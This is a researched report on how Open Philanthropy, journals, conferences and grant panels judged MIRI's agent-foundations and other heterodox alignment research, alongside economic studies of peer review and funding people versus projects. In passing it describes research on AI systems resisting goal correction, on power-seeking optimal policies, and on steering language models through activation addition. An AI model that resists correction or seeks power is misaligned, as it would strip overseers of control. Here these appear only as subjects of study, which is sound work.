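MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If this was true, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from the bad reviews.

Suppose there are 100 research groups, and 50 of them have made real progress. Reviewers are unimpressed by 45 of the groups without progress and by 40 of the groups with it. Of the 85 groups with bad reviews, 40, or 47%, have made progress. A funder who gave each group a 50% chance of having made progress should therefore lower that estimate by only three points after a bad review. If the reviewers were better at recognising progress, and were unimpressed by only 15 of the groups that had made it, a bad review would lower the chance from 50% to 25%.

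Groups doing weak work can use the warning just as well as groups doing good work. In the first case, all 85 groups could say that they had expected bad reviews. If all 100 groups had made that prediction, it would have come true slightly more often for the groups without progress. A correct warning is therefore no evidence in a group's favour. A funder who accepts it would keep roughly the same belief as before, so someone who started with a 10% chance would end with 9%. That earlier belief needs a basis, which will usually be trust in the researchers.

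In a note that Soares included with his comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a reason to believe the warning. He predicted that methods people could use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have found such a method themselves. On this view, the difficulty of a proof is a poor measure of its value. Even if that is right, trivial results also look simple, so a funder needs another way to tell valuable results from trivial ones. Soares hoped that MIRI would provide one by building a record of problems it had solved or failed to solve.

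The reviews only partly support the warning. Christiano's relative optimism fits it, and so does the complaint about the standard forecasting method. But the reviewers could tell MIRI's papers apart, and they praised the one that belonged to an established field. A reviewer can also find a gap in a proof without knowing MIRI's long-term plans. Dewey was still unconvinced after a great many conversations with MIRI. The warning is a better answer to the judgment that the problems were unimportant than to the judgment that the papers were slight.

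### Dewey's estimate and Soares's reply

Dewey published his own view of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a clear statement of why the work mattered, so he reconstructed the argument. In his reconstruction, advanced AI will have a huge impact and people may be unable to intervene past some point, so even minor design mistakes could be catastrophic. Designers will probably make many mistakes if they have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, so researchers should start by working one out. Dewey saw this as a case for basic science, which has often produced important discoveries that nobody could have predicted.

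He agreed with much of it. He thought existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody could explain why it would be aligned. He laid out his doubts in three steps.

Dewey initially put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI systems at about 25%. MIRI wanted something like a complete set of axioms for good reasoning, and he had not found a case where such a set had helped anyone design an AI system or correct a fault in one. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

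The work also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, even those who took alignment seriously. Dewey considered whether they had misunderstood it. He believed that philosophers had misunderstood MIRI's work on decision theory, because few of them advocated it but the handful he knew who had studied it closely thought well of it. But the 2016 reviewers had mostly described MIRI's papers accurately, and had praised one, so he doubted that misunderstanding was the main cause here. He therefore estimated a chance of about 20% that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place.

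However, other research aimed to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and Dewey was about 75% confident that this approach was more promising. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. If this approach worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add, and his final estimate was about 10%.

Even the 10% partly reflected trust in MIRI's researchers. Dewey considered them thoughtful, and he wrote that their confidence significantly raised the lowest probability he was willing to give. He thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. Ten per cent was enough to make him want to fund some of this work, because other funders were likely to neglect it, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

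Soares called the reconstruction decent but changed the step about catastrophic mistakes. He worried about early decisions that seem small but later make a system extremely hard to align. His example was the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security holes. Soares thought a careful team without the right theory would most likely get stuck, either because its system did not work or because the team could see that the system was misaligned but did not know how to fix it.

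He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's work on causality were better examples. They show that theory can change practice, but each gave researchers a tool for one kind of reasoning, not a complete account of an ideal agent. They are better precedents for the modest aim of clarifying basic ideas than for the complete theory that Dewey doubted.

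### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant once, but said it was unlikely to still be renewing it in two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Before that period was up, in October 2017, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, compared with the $1.5 million a year it had refused 14 months earlier.

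Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the large grant. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and the staff had never before found anyone of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. They had also made several other grants in AI safety by then, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement of its approach. On balance, the technical advisors' opinions still left the staff sceptical, but the staff were now more confident that the research had at least a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI had to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere as a condition of the grant.

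It was reasonable to give a favourable review more weight than an unfavourable one. In the example of the 100 groups, reviewers are impressed by 10 of the groups with progress and 5 of the groups without it, so one favourable review raises the chance of progress from 50% to 67%. This assumes the funder asked only one person. If it asked ten independent reviewers, at least one would be impressed by a group with progress 89% of the time and by a group without it 65% of the time. Learning only that somebody was impressed would then raise the chance of progress from 50% to 58%. Open Philanthropy does not say how many people it asked about logical induction.

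The change surprised at least one informed sceptic. He had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable, and he conceded the bet.

Two more general grants followed, and Open Philanthropy published no new technical review with either. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $7,703,750, also over two years. Good Ventures' record of the 2020 grant lists $6.24 million, which is the part from Open Philanthropy's main funders. Both times, the staff saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before and left the amount to a committee.

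That committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisors. They read and discussed material from several organisations, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* acknowledged that staff were not giving these organisations as much oversight as they wanted, and that they believed individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply Open Philanthropy had investigated. Habryka had counted Open Philanthropy's support among the reasons for the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to MIRI, although Open Philanthropy was still publicly sceptical of MIRI's research when it last explained its own reasons in detail.

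The four general grants total $14.6 million, and the $500,000 grant that followed the 2016 review is about 3% of that. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 in June 2018 for a program to retrain programmers (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, 2018). It sent smaller sums through MIRI to AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about AI, but these did not pay for MIRI's own research.

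### Would the research have passed on its merits?

If Open Philanthropy had considered only the research in 2016, it would certainly have refused to fund MIRI's expansion and might well have given nothing, because it had concluded that agent foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could support. The best argument for a small grant based on the research was that the reviewers might be wrong. The 2017 decision is harder to classify because it followed a favourable review of a new result. A panel that included the favourable reviewer would have been divided, but most of the technical advice was still sceptical, so a majority would probably have voted against MIRI.

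MIRI's work would have continued if Open Philanthropy had refused to fund it in 2016. MIRI had at least $2.4 million in reserve, spent about $2 million a year, and expected to raise $1.6–2 million that year without Open Philanthropy. The later grants mattered more. MIRI calculated that Open Philanthropy would cover about 60% of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021, so without those grants it would have been much smaller unless other donors had made up the difference.

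The choice of papers makes the verdict on MIRI's progress less certain. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what another new researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Christiano, who was one of its advisors. Both reasons were sensible for a funder deciding whether to pay for more staff, but the resulting sample is a poor guide to MIRI's best work.

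MIRI had also submitted a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another when each is as complex as the other, but Open Philanthropy excluded it because the paper did not meet its other criteria. Soares had given that paper an over 40% chance of a "good" verdict, higher than for any of the four written papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed. He later said he had offered the two weakest papers as a single result about the conflict between them, and would have chosen differently if he had wanted to impress outsiders. His options were limited because MIRI had published only ten papers on its technical agendas in the 15 months to March 2016.

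A better selection of papers could have changed the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student. It would have done much less to change the advisors' view that the problems were not crucial, because that view was about the research agenda. The theorem-proving paper, for example, impressed a reviewer with a difficult result but left an advisor unconvinced that it would make AI any safer.

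## How journals, conferences and an open grant competition judged the work

### The 2015 grant competition

MIRI's research had passed a project review a year before Open Philanthropy reviewed it. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, invited proposals for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Elon Musk paid for most of the competition, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Experts reviewed almost 300 proposals, and Tegmark (2015) announced the 37 winning teams in *And the winners are…*. The teams would share roughly $7 million over three years.

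Both of MIRI's proposals won. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), the larger grant was $250,000 over three years for its own research, and the smaller was $49,310 for AI Impacts. Two other winners planned to work with MIRI researchers. Ramana Kumar received $36,750 to study self-reference in HOL, the logic that he and Fallenstein used for their self-checking programs. Owain Evans, at the Future of Humanity Institute, received $227,212 to develop algorithms that learn what people want from their often irrational behaviour. Of the four grants, only Kumar's and the one for MIRI's own research funded agent foundations. Those two add up to $286,750, or about 4% of the competition's total.

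The $250,000 grant funded unconventional work that MIRI had not designed to please a panel. According to the abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the applicants planned to develop simple mathematical models of "corrigible" agents, which would have no incentive to resist when programmers correct their goals. They also planned early work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and on cooperation between agents. They compared this work to the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket for spaceflight. The grant was also large for this competition, whose organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

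The panel also funded IDSIA, a Swiss AI lab, to study machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that work. In its summary, IDSIA dismissed the main alternative, mathematical proofs about a machine's behaviour, as "not proving much at all". Kumar's project depended on such proofs. With 37 grants to award, the panel could support both projects without deciding whether MIRI's approach was right. A funder considering whether to pay for one organisation's expansion has to make that judgement.

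This competition counts against the claim that project review always rejects heterodox work, but the conditions favoured MIRI. All the applicants had accepted that AI safety was worth studying, so MIRI did not have to compete with ordinary computer science. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) notes that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, and that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The organisers also knew the field well. Daniel Dewey, one of the most involved, was then at the Future of Humanity Institute and later doubted MIRI's agenda as Open Philanthropy's program officer.

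The grants were also small. MIRI expected them to cover about $100,000 of its planned $1,825,000 budget for 2016 (*MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser*, 2015), so the panel had approved a modest project rather than an organisation of MIRI's size.

### Functional decision theory and its referee

MIRI's work on how an agent should act when others can predict its decisions fared worse at a philosophy journal. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a new theory of rational choice, which is easiest to explain with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. You may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

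Causal decision theory, the most popular decision theory among philosophers, compares what each choice would cause. Under this theory, you should take both boxes and gain an extra $1,000, because your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that you should ask which output of your decision procedure would have the best results. The predictor's forecast depends on that same procedure, so if its output is "take one box", the closed box probably contains the million. They would take one box even if both boxes were transparent and they could see the million.

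Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a journal he has not named. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because the authors had already revised it once and serious problems remained. Schwarz published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which readers were discussing by January 2019.

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory is wrong. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know that nothing like this will happen again. A follower of the theory refuses to pay, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz considers this insane, since the blackmail is already happening. But he did not count his disagreement against the paper, because journal papers rarely convince him. He asked whether the paper made a significant point, was clear, was correctly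 placed in the literature and supported its claims with coherent arguments. He thought it met only the first standard.

One of Schwarz's main complaints was that Yudkowsky and Soares defined their theory in two different ways. In some passages they asked what would happen if the agent performed an action, and in others what would happen if the theory recommended it. The difference matters in cases of blackmail. Refusing to pay is supposed to be good because the blackmailer would then probably never make the threat, so the value of refusing comes mostly from situations in which there is no threat to refuse. Only the second definition allows this, and Schwarz advised them to use it throughout.

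That definition also leaves a gap in the theory which, unlike the first complaint, better writing could not have fixed. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, and its output for a given input is as fixed as the sum of 2 and 2. To compare two choices, the agent has to suppose that the function gives an output it does not give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption of this kind, including both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no method for reasoning about such cases and called this the main open question.

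Schwarz also disputed the claim that followers of functional decision theory do better than other agents. He imagined someone who would be miserable as a parent, but whose father probably faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist. Under the theory, someone who prefers a miserable life to none should therefore have children, and will be worse off than a follower of causal decision theory. A reader objected that such cases are impossible if the father and child are certain to choose alike. Schwarz replied that he meant cases where they are only likely to. He accepted that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but did not think this was the right test.

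Other objections concerned accuracy and originality. Yudkowsky and Soares said they could easily adapt a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved for causal decision theory, but Schwarz thought their theory violated the theorem's first assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares also failed to mention similar proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.

Two members of MIRI's staff later accepted that the paper had neglected earlier philosophy. One of them also thought that academic philosophers cared less about MIRI's question, which was which theory would have good results if an AI used it. That question can have a different answer from the question of what is rational. A philosopher can believe that taking both boxes is rational and still prefer to build a machine that takes one, because the builder acts before the predictor fills the boxes. But Yudkowsky and Soares had subtitled their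 paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" and sent it to a philosophy journal, so it was fair for Schwarz to judge it as philosophy.

### The version that a leading journal accepted

Soares also wrote a paper about the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), with Ben Levinstein, a philosopher then at Rutgers University. They presented it at a workshop on formal epistemology. In the story behind the title, Death predicts which of two cities you will visit tomorrow and looks for you there. Under causal decision theory, the more certain you are that you will stay in Damascus, the better fleeing looks, and once you are certain that you will flee, staying looks better.

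MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that *The Journal of Philosophy*, which a poll had ranked second in the field for quality, had accepted the paper. Toner cited this acceptance in favour of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 grant. In the published version (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), Levinstein had become the first author, and the "fatal counterexamples" to the rival theories were now called "counterexamples". The change is small, but Schwarz had complained about this kind of overstatement, since most defenders of the rival theories do not think the examples refute those theories.

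A leading journal was evidently willing to publish a defence of the theory. Levinstein's knowledge of the literature probably helped, but the two papers were different and may have had different referees, so comparing them does not reliably show how much a co-author from the discipline adds. Acceptance also did not mean that philosophers had adopted the theory. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had read the earlier paper and a revised version of this one, wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that academic decision theorists did not take the theory seriously, although many people in the online rationalist community did.

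### Computer science conferences

Computer science conferences accepted several papers from these programs. In much of the field, conferences matter more than journals, and many referee full papers.

| Paper | Conference | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar on self-checking programs | Interactive Theorem Proving | 2015 |
| Agents that predict equally complex agents | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence | 2016 |
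| Logical induction, short version | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge | 2017 |
| Turner's first power-seeking theorems | NeurIPS | 2021 |
| Turner's later power-seeking theorems | NeurIPS | 2022 |
| A method of steering language models | Association for Computational Linguistics | 2024 |

Open Philanthropy left the second paper out of its 2016 review. The paper's acceptance supports Soares's complaint that the review's selection of papers made MIRI's work look weaker than it was.

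Logical induction is MIRI's best-known result, but it has received little formal review. MIRI put the full paper online in September 2016 and planned to submit it to journals. MIRI's *Revisions*, an incomplete history of its papers, lists a conference or journal for several others but not for this one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant 2017), the version published through a conference, is 15 pages long. Open Philanthropy's large 2017 grant therefore relied on one enthusiastic reader of the result.

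Turner had more success with large machine learning conferences. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many environments the best strategies for most goals keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the argument to agents that do not choose perfectly. NeurIPS accepted their paper even though its abstract begins with the danger that powerful AI systems may seek power. This counts against a worry Habryka had heard from several authors, that peer review forces people to remove what matters most for alignment.

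But these acceptances provide little evidence about shard theory, because the 2021 theorems describe agents that maximise their reward, and shard theory denies that training usually produces such agents. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questioned how much theorems of this kind reveal about the risk of catastrophe, a question that conference referees do not have to settle.

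Turner's team had a mixed record in its experiments on steering language models. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) changed a model's output by adding the difference between its internal activity on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The Long-Term Future Fund had paid David Udell, a co-author, to work with Turner's group. The team later expanded and retitled the paper for ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference. By then other researchers had released stronger methods, and the team acknowledged in the new abstract that its method did not match the best of them. Gavin Leech, another co-author, lists the paper as a preprint.

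A related method did much better. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) won an Outstanding Paper Award at the computational linguistics conference and an award in its ethics, bias and fairness area. Turner and Hubinger were co-authors. These awards are the strongest endorsement any of these venues gave to work connected with the four programs. The paper is also the closest of that work to mainstream machine learning, and a referee could see its value without knowing shard theory.

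Kosoy and Wentworth put fewer of their best-known ideas through peer review. They used online posts, which needed no editor's approval, to develop much of the work that impressed funders. MIRI's staff thought Kosoy's paper on optimal predictors was useful research but a poor way to build relationships with academics, and said only that they might revise it for publication. Wentworth and Lorell released *Natural Latents* as a preprint. The lack of peer review for this work is not much evidence for or against either program.

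### What the referees objected to

Schwarz's objections to the paper were about clarity, gaps in the theory, neglected literature and, in a few places, errors. He agreed that the paper made a significant point, and he denied that the editors had rejected it because the authors were outsiders or had broken obscure academic conventions. People sometimes attribute the poor reception of heterodox work to reviewers disliking its unfamiliar style or not seeing its point, but his report supports neither explanation.

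The 2016 reviewers of MIRI's work complained much more about motivation than Schwarz did, partly because they were advising Open Philanthropy on whether more papers like it would be worth funding, while Schwarz was judging whether a paper should be published in a journal.

One rejection is weak evidence against the theory. Schwarz points out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he thought this paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision. His reasons are more informative than the decision because readers can check them against the paper.

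### Why accepting a paper differs from funding a plan

A referee can check the results in a finished paper, but a panel reviewing a three-year plan has to guess what the researchers will find.

Authors also choose which results to submit and can try again elsewhere. Suppose a paper has a 20% chance of acceptance at each of five journals, which decide independently. An author who tries them in turn has a 67% chance of publishing it, and most readers will never hear about the rejections. A research plan seldom gets so many chances, and its grant also has to pay for the work that fails.

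The results of MIRI's $250,000 project differed considerably from its plan. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, lists six papers from its first year or so. Among them are the papers on inductive coherence and delayed answers, which did badly in Open Philanthropy's review. The list also includes the paper on agents that predict one another and the one on logical induction, the project's largest result. The project's abstract does not mention the subject of logical induction, uncertainty about mathematical statements. It does mention agents that are part of their world, and the researchers counted the result as progress on that problem. The 2015 panel could judge whether the problem was a good one, but it had to trust the researchers' ability to find a worthwhile result, much as a trust-based funder would.

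## Experiments on project review and on funding people rather than projects

Economists have studied research funding in medicine and other sciences with far more data than anyone has on alignment grants. Some studies follow thousands of applications, and a few assign proposals to reviewers at random. This research can help show how reviewers treat unusual ideas and what scientists do when a funder gives them freedom. It cannot show whether choosing people or choosing projects finds better research, because none of the studies below randomly assigned funders to one method or the other.

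### Long funding and freedom to change course

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant but strongly advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and within four years he had good evidence that the method worked. The NIH renewed the grant, and in 2007 Capecchi shared a Nobel prize for the research.

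*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a comparison of two ways of funding biologists. A typical NIH grant funds a specified project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may lose the funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private medical research organisation, appoints scientists, usually for five years, and lets them change direction when an idea does not work. Its first renewal review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointments receive two more years of funding while they look for other support.

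The study compares 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. The HHMI scientists already had stronger records, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists and compared how much each group's output changed. They dropped 49 people who had no good match, which left 417.

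In the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and their number of papers among the most cited 1% in the life sciences by 97%. HHMI's scientists began to diverge from the comparison group only four or five years after the appointment. They also moved further from their earlier topics.

HHMI's scientists also seem to have failed more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, and estimated that HHMI's scientists published 35% more flops. They consider this a sign of risk-taking, because choosing more talented people would not be expected to produce more failures. But the same methods also show about 25% more papers overall, so much of the increase in flops could come from publishing more. The number of papers in the least cited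 quarter of the field, a second measure of failure, also rose, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

The study's main weakness is that HHMI did not choose scientists at random. It may have picked people who were about to do their best work, whoever funded them. Women were more likely to receive appointments than men with similar records. Nintil's *grant peer review*, a blog's survey of the research, suggests one possible explanation is that the judges knew these women were better researchers than their publications showed. If so, comparing scientists with similar publications would not remove the difference between those HHMI chose and those it didn't. HHMI's scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants.

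The comparison group is an even bigger limitation for choosing between trust and project review. The juries that awarded the early-career prizes had also judged people rather than projects, so the study compares two groups of scientists whom experts had picked for their promise and who then worked under different terms. It is good evidence that talented scientists do more important work with long and flexible funding, but almost no evidence that judging people is a better way to find such scientists.

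Grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which last up to five years and average €2 million, provide a partial check on the HHMI result. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) compared the papers that successful and unsuccessful applicants published in the five years before and after applying. The grants did not lead established scientists to do more highly novel work. Early-career grant recipients did more of it than applicants rejected in the final round, partly because the rejected applicants did less than before. Five years may be too short to see the full effect, since HHMI's scientists took nearly that long to pull ahead. Another analysis, summarised by the labour economics institute IZA, found that ERC grants raised productivity over nine years in several fields. Generous grants may therefore increase how much scientists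 produce without making their work more unusual.

### Do reviewers penalise unusual ideas?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, redesigned the first round of a medical school's grant competition to study the reviewers. The school received 150 proposals for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored 15 anonymous, randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10. A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

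The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points worse than the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the more conventional ones, slightly more novelty improved scores. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017) similarly argues that organisations prefer moderate novelty when choosing research and development projects.

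Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but could not make a proposal more novel while keeping everything else about it the same. They controlled for each proposal's topic, length and references and for the author's record, which they could do for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They also could not rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

Their result about expertise is firmer because it rests on the random assignment. Reviewers scored the proposals closest to their own research about one point lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's faults, and found little sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

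The penalty at the ERC fell on applicants who had published novel work. Veugelers and colleagues studied 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013, when the ERC's stated mission was to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Applicants were less likely to win a grant if at least one of their recent papers was among the most novel 1% in its field, judged by whether it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. This was true even if they also had very highly cited papers. The penalty was larger for early-career scientists and, according to a 2025 version of the study, for those outside the top institutions. *Does it pay to do novel science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2019) found much the same in a Swiss program, where novel scientists were more likely to apply but received lower ratings and less funding.

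Veugelers and colleagues had no access to the proposals, so they cannot tell whether the panels disliked the applicants' plans or their records. The records probably mattered a lot. In the first round, a panel of 13 to 17 scientists had to reject almost four-fifths of 100 to 200 applications, and Veugelers and colleagues suspect that the panels relied on quick signs of quality such as citations and journal prestige. These signs undervalue novel papers, which take longer to attract citations and tend to appear in less prestigious journals. A trust-based funder who used the same signs would also undervalue novel work. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers often avoided this by reading an applicant's posts, but that works only if they can judge the posts.

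Removing outside reviewers does not always make a funder bolder either. Veugelers and colleagues describe a US National Science Foundation program for risky research whose staff could approve grants without outside review. The staff routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

### How panels combine opinions

Panels can also become more cautious when their members compare scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two medical research competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a made-up range of scores attributed to other experts and could then change their own score. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

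This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a reviewer who starts with a very high score can hardly be shown a higher one. Among reviewers with scores in the middle of the range, the simplest comparison gives a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56. Comparing the same reviewers' reactions to different proposals shows a clearer difference, with a cut of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51. The written comments help explain the difference. Reviewers who saw lower scores mostly looked again for weaknesses they had missed, while those who saw higher ones more often wrote that they were confident in their first judgment. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours proposals with few faults over those that combine serious faults with great strengths.

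Averaging reviewers' scores can put a divisive proposal at a disadvantage, even if the reviewers never see one another's scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that agencies typically average scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to earn consistently high ratings. Suppose five reviewers all give one proposal 7 out of 10, while another gets three 10s and two 2s. The first has the higher average, 7 to 6.8. A funder hoping for a few very large successes might prefer the second, because three of the five reviewers gave it the highest possible score.

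Choosing a wider mix of reviewers may help. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 354 people judged 101 entries to a NASA robotic arm competition, and argues that differences in expertise help evaluators recognise innovation. But these entries proposed solutions to a stated problem, which are easier to judge than plans to find the right problem.

### Do review scores predict results?

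Reviewers could be biased against novelty and still be good at choosing research overall. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. On average, a grant whose review score was one standard deviation worse produced papers with 15% fewer citations in total.

The scores still predicted results after Li and Agha controlled for each scientist's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. This is the best evidence here against relying on track record alone. The panels had apparently noticed something useful that was missing from a summary of the scientist's career. Some of it may have been the scientist's reputation among the reviewers, but reading the proposal probably contributed too.

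Ferric Fang and coauthors reanalysed the same data and reached a less favourable conclusion in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They looked only at the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better (lower is better) and found that the scores did little to separate productive grants from unproductive ones. Both results can be true, because an average difference of 15% is easy to detect in a very large sample but does not help much in choosing between two grants if some grants produce many times as many citations as others. One scientist told Science News that there was "a lot of scatter at every score" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

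Panels may therefore be reasonably good at finding weak applications but poor at ranking strong ones. Both studies used only funded grants, so they cannot show what rejected projects would have achieved. If panels reject the most unusual proposals, the studies omit the cases that matter most for heterodox research. Measuring success by citations is also a problem, because citations reflect how much other scientists used or discussed a paper and so tend to favour work in large fields whose researchers share a set of problems.

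### How often experts agree

A proposal's score depends heavily on who reviews it. In the medical school experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences in reviewers' generosity explained 19%. Most of the rest came from particular reviewers liking or disliking particular proposals. Boudreau and colleagues also cite earlier research in which reviewers agreed about funding barely more often than they would by chance.

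AI safety researchers may agree even less. In *TASTE*, by Baig and colleagues, ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals, all written by an AI model. At first, their preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The paper reports 77% agreement, but only for a selected set of comparisons.

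Researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, but this did not raise agreement overall. When Baig and colleagues compared the revised preferences with those of researchers in a different pair, agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, and that figure comes from just 65 comparisons. The benchmark's 77% also requires a gap of at least two points between the two proposals on a five-point scale. Experts can apparently agree on some clear cases, but a funder also has to decide on the rest.

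Baig and colleagues used the recorded discussions to classify the reasons for disagreement.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how future AI systems will behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
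| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question it started from | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading would fix the misreadings, and the researchers had little time. When Baig and colleagues announced the benchmark on LessWrong, a reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. But the two most common reasons for disagreement are harder to remove, and they are also the main ones in disputes about heterodox alignment research. Daniel Dewey, for example, studied MIRI's agenda at length and still had different expectations from MIRI's about what future AI systems would be like.

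AI models could not replace the experts either. Baig and colleagues tested models in August 2026, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark's preferred answers 60% of the time, up from 48% before it was allowed to reason for longer. The other models did not clearly beat chance.

### Which findings apply to alignment?

Evan Hubinger's case for giving proven alignment researchers "a sort of tenure" resembles HHMI's policy of funding people rather than projects. The HHMI study supports that comparison only if the conditions were similar, and several were not.

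| Condition | HHMI scientists | The alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Proven results | Usually at least one highly cited paper from their own laboratory | Conference papers for MIRI and, later, Turner; mainly online posts for Wentworth and Kosoy |
| Clear feedback | Experiments can show within a few years whether an idea works | Others can check a proof, but not yet whether it will help align advanced AI |
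| Long funding | Usually five years, then two more if not renewed | Usually between six months and three years |
| Strict outside review at renewal | Yes, especially after the second term | Rarely |
| Freedom to change direction | Yes | Largely yes |

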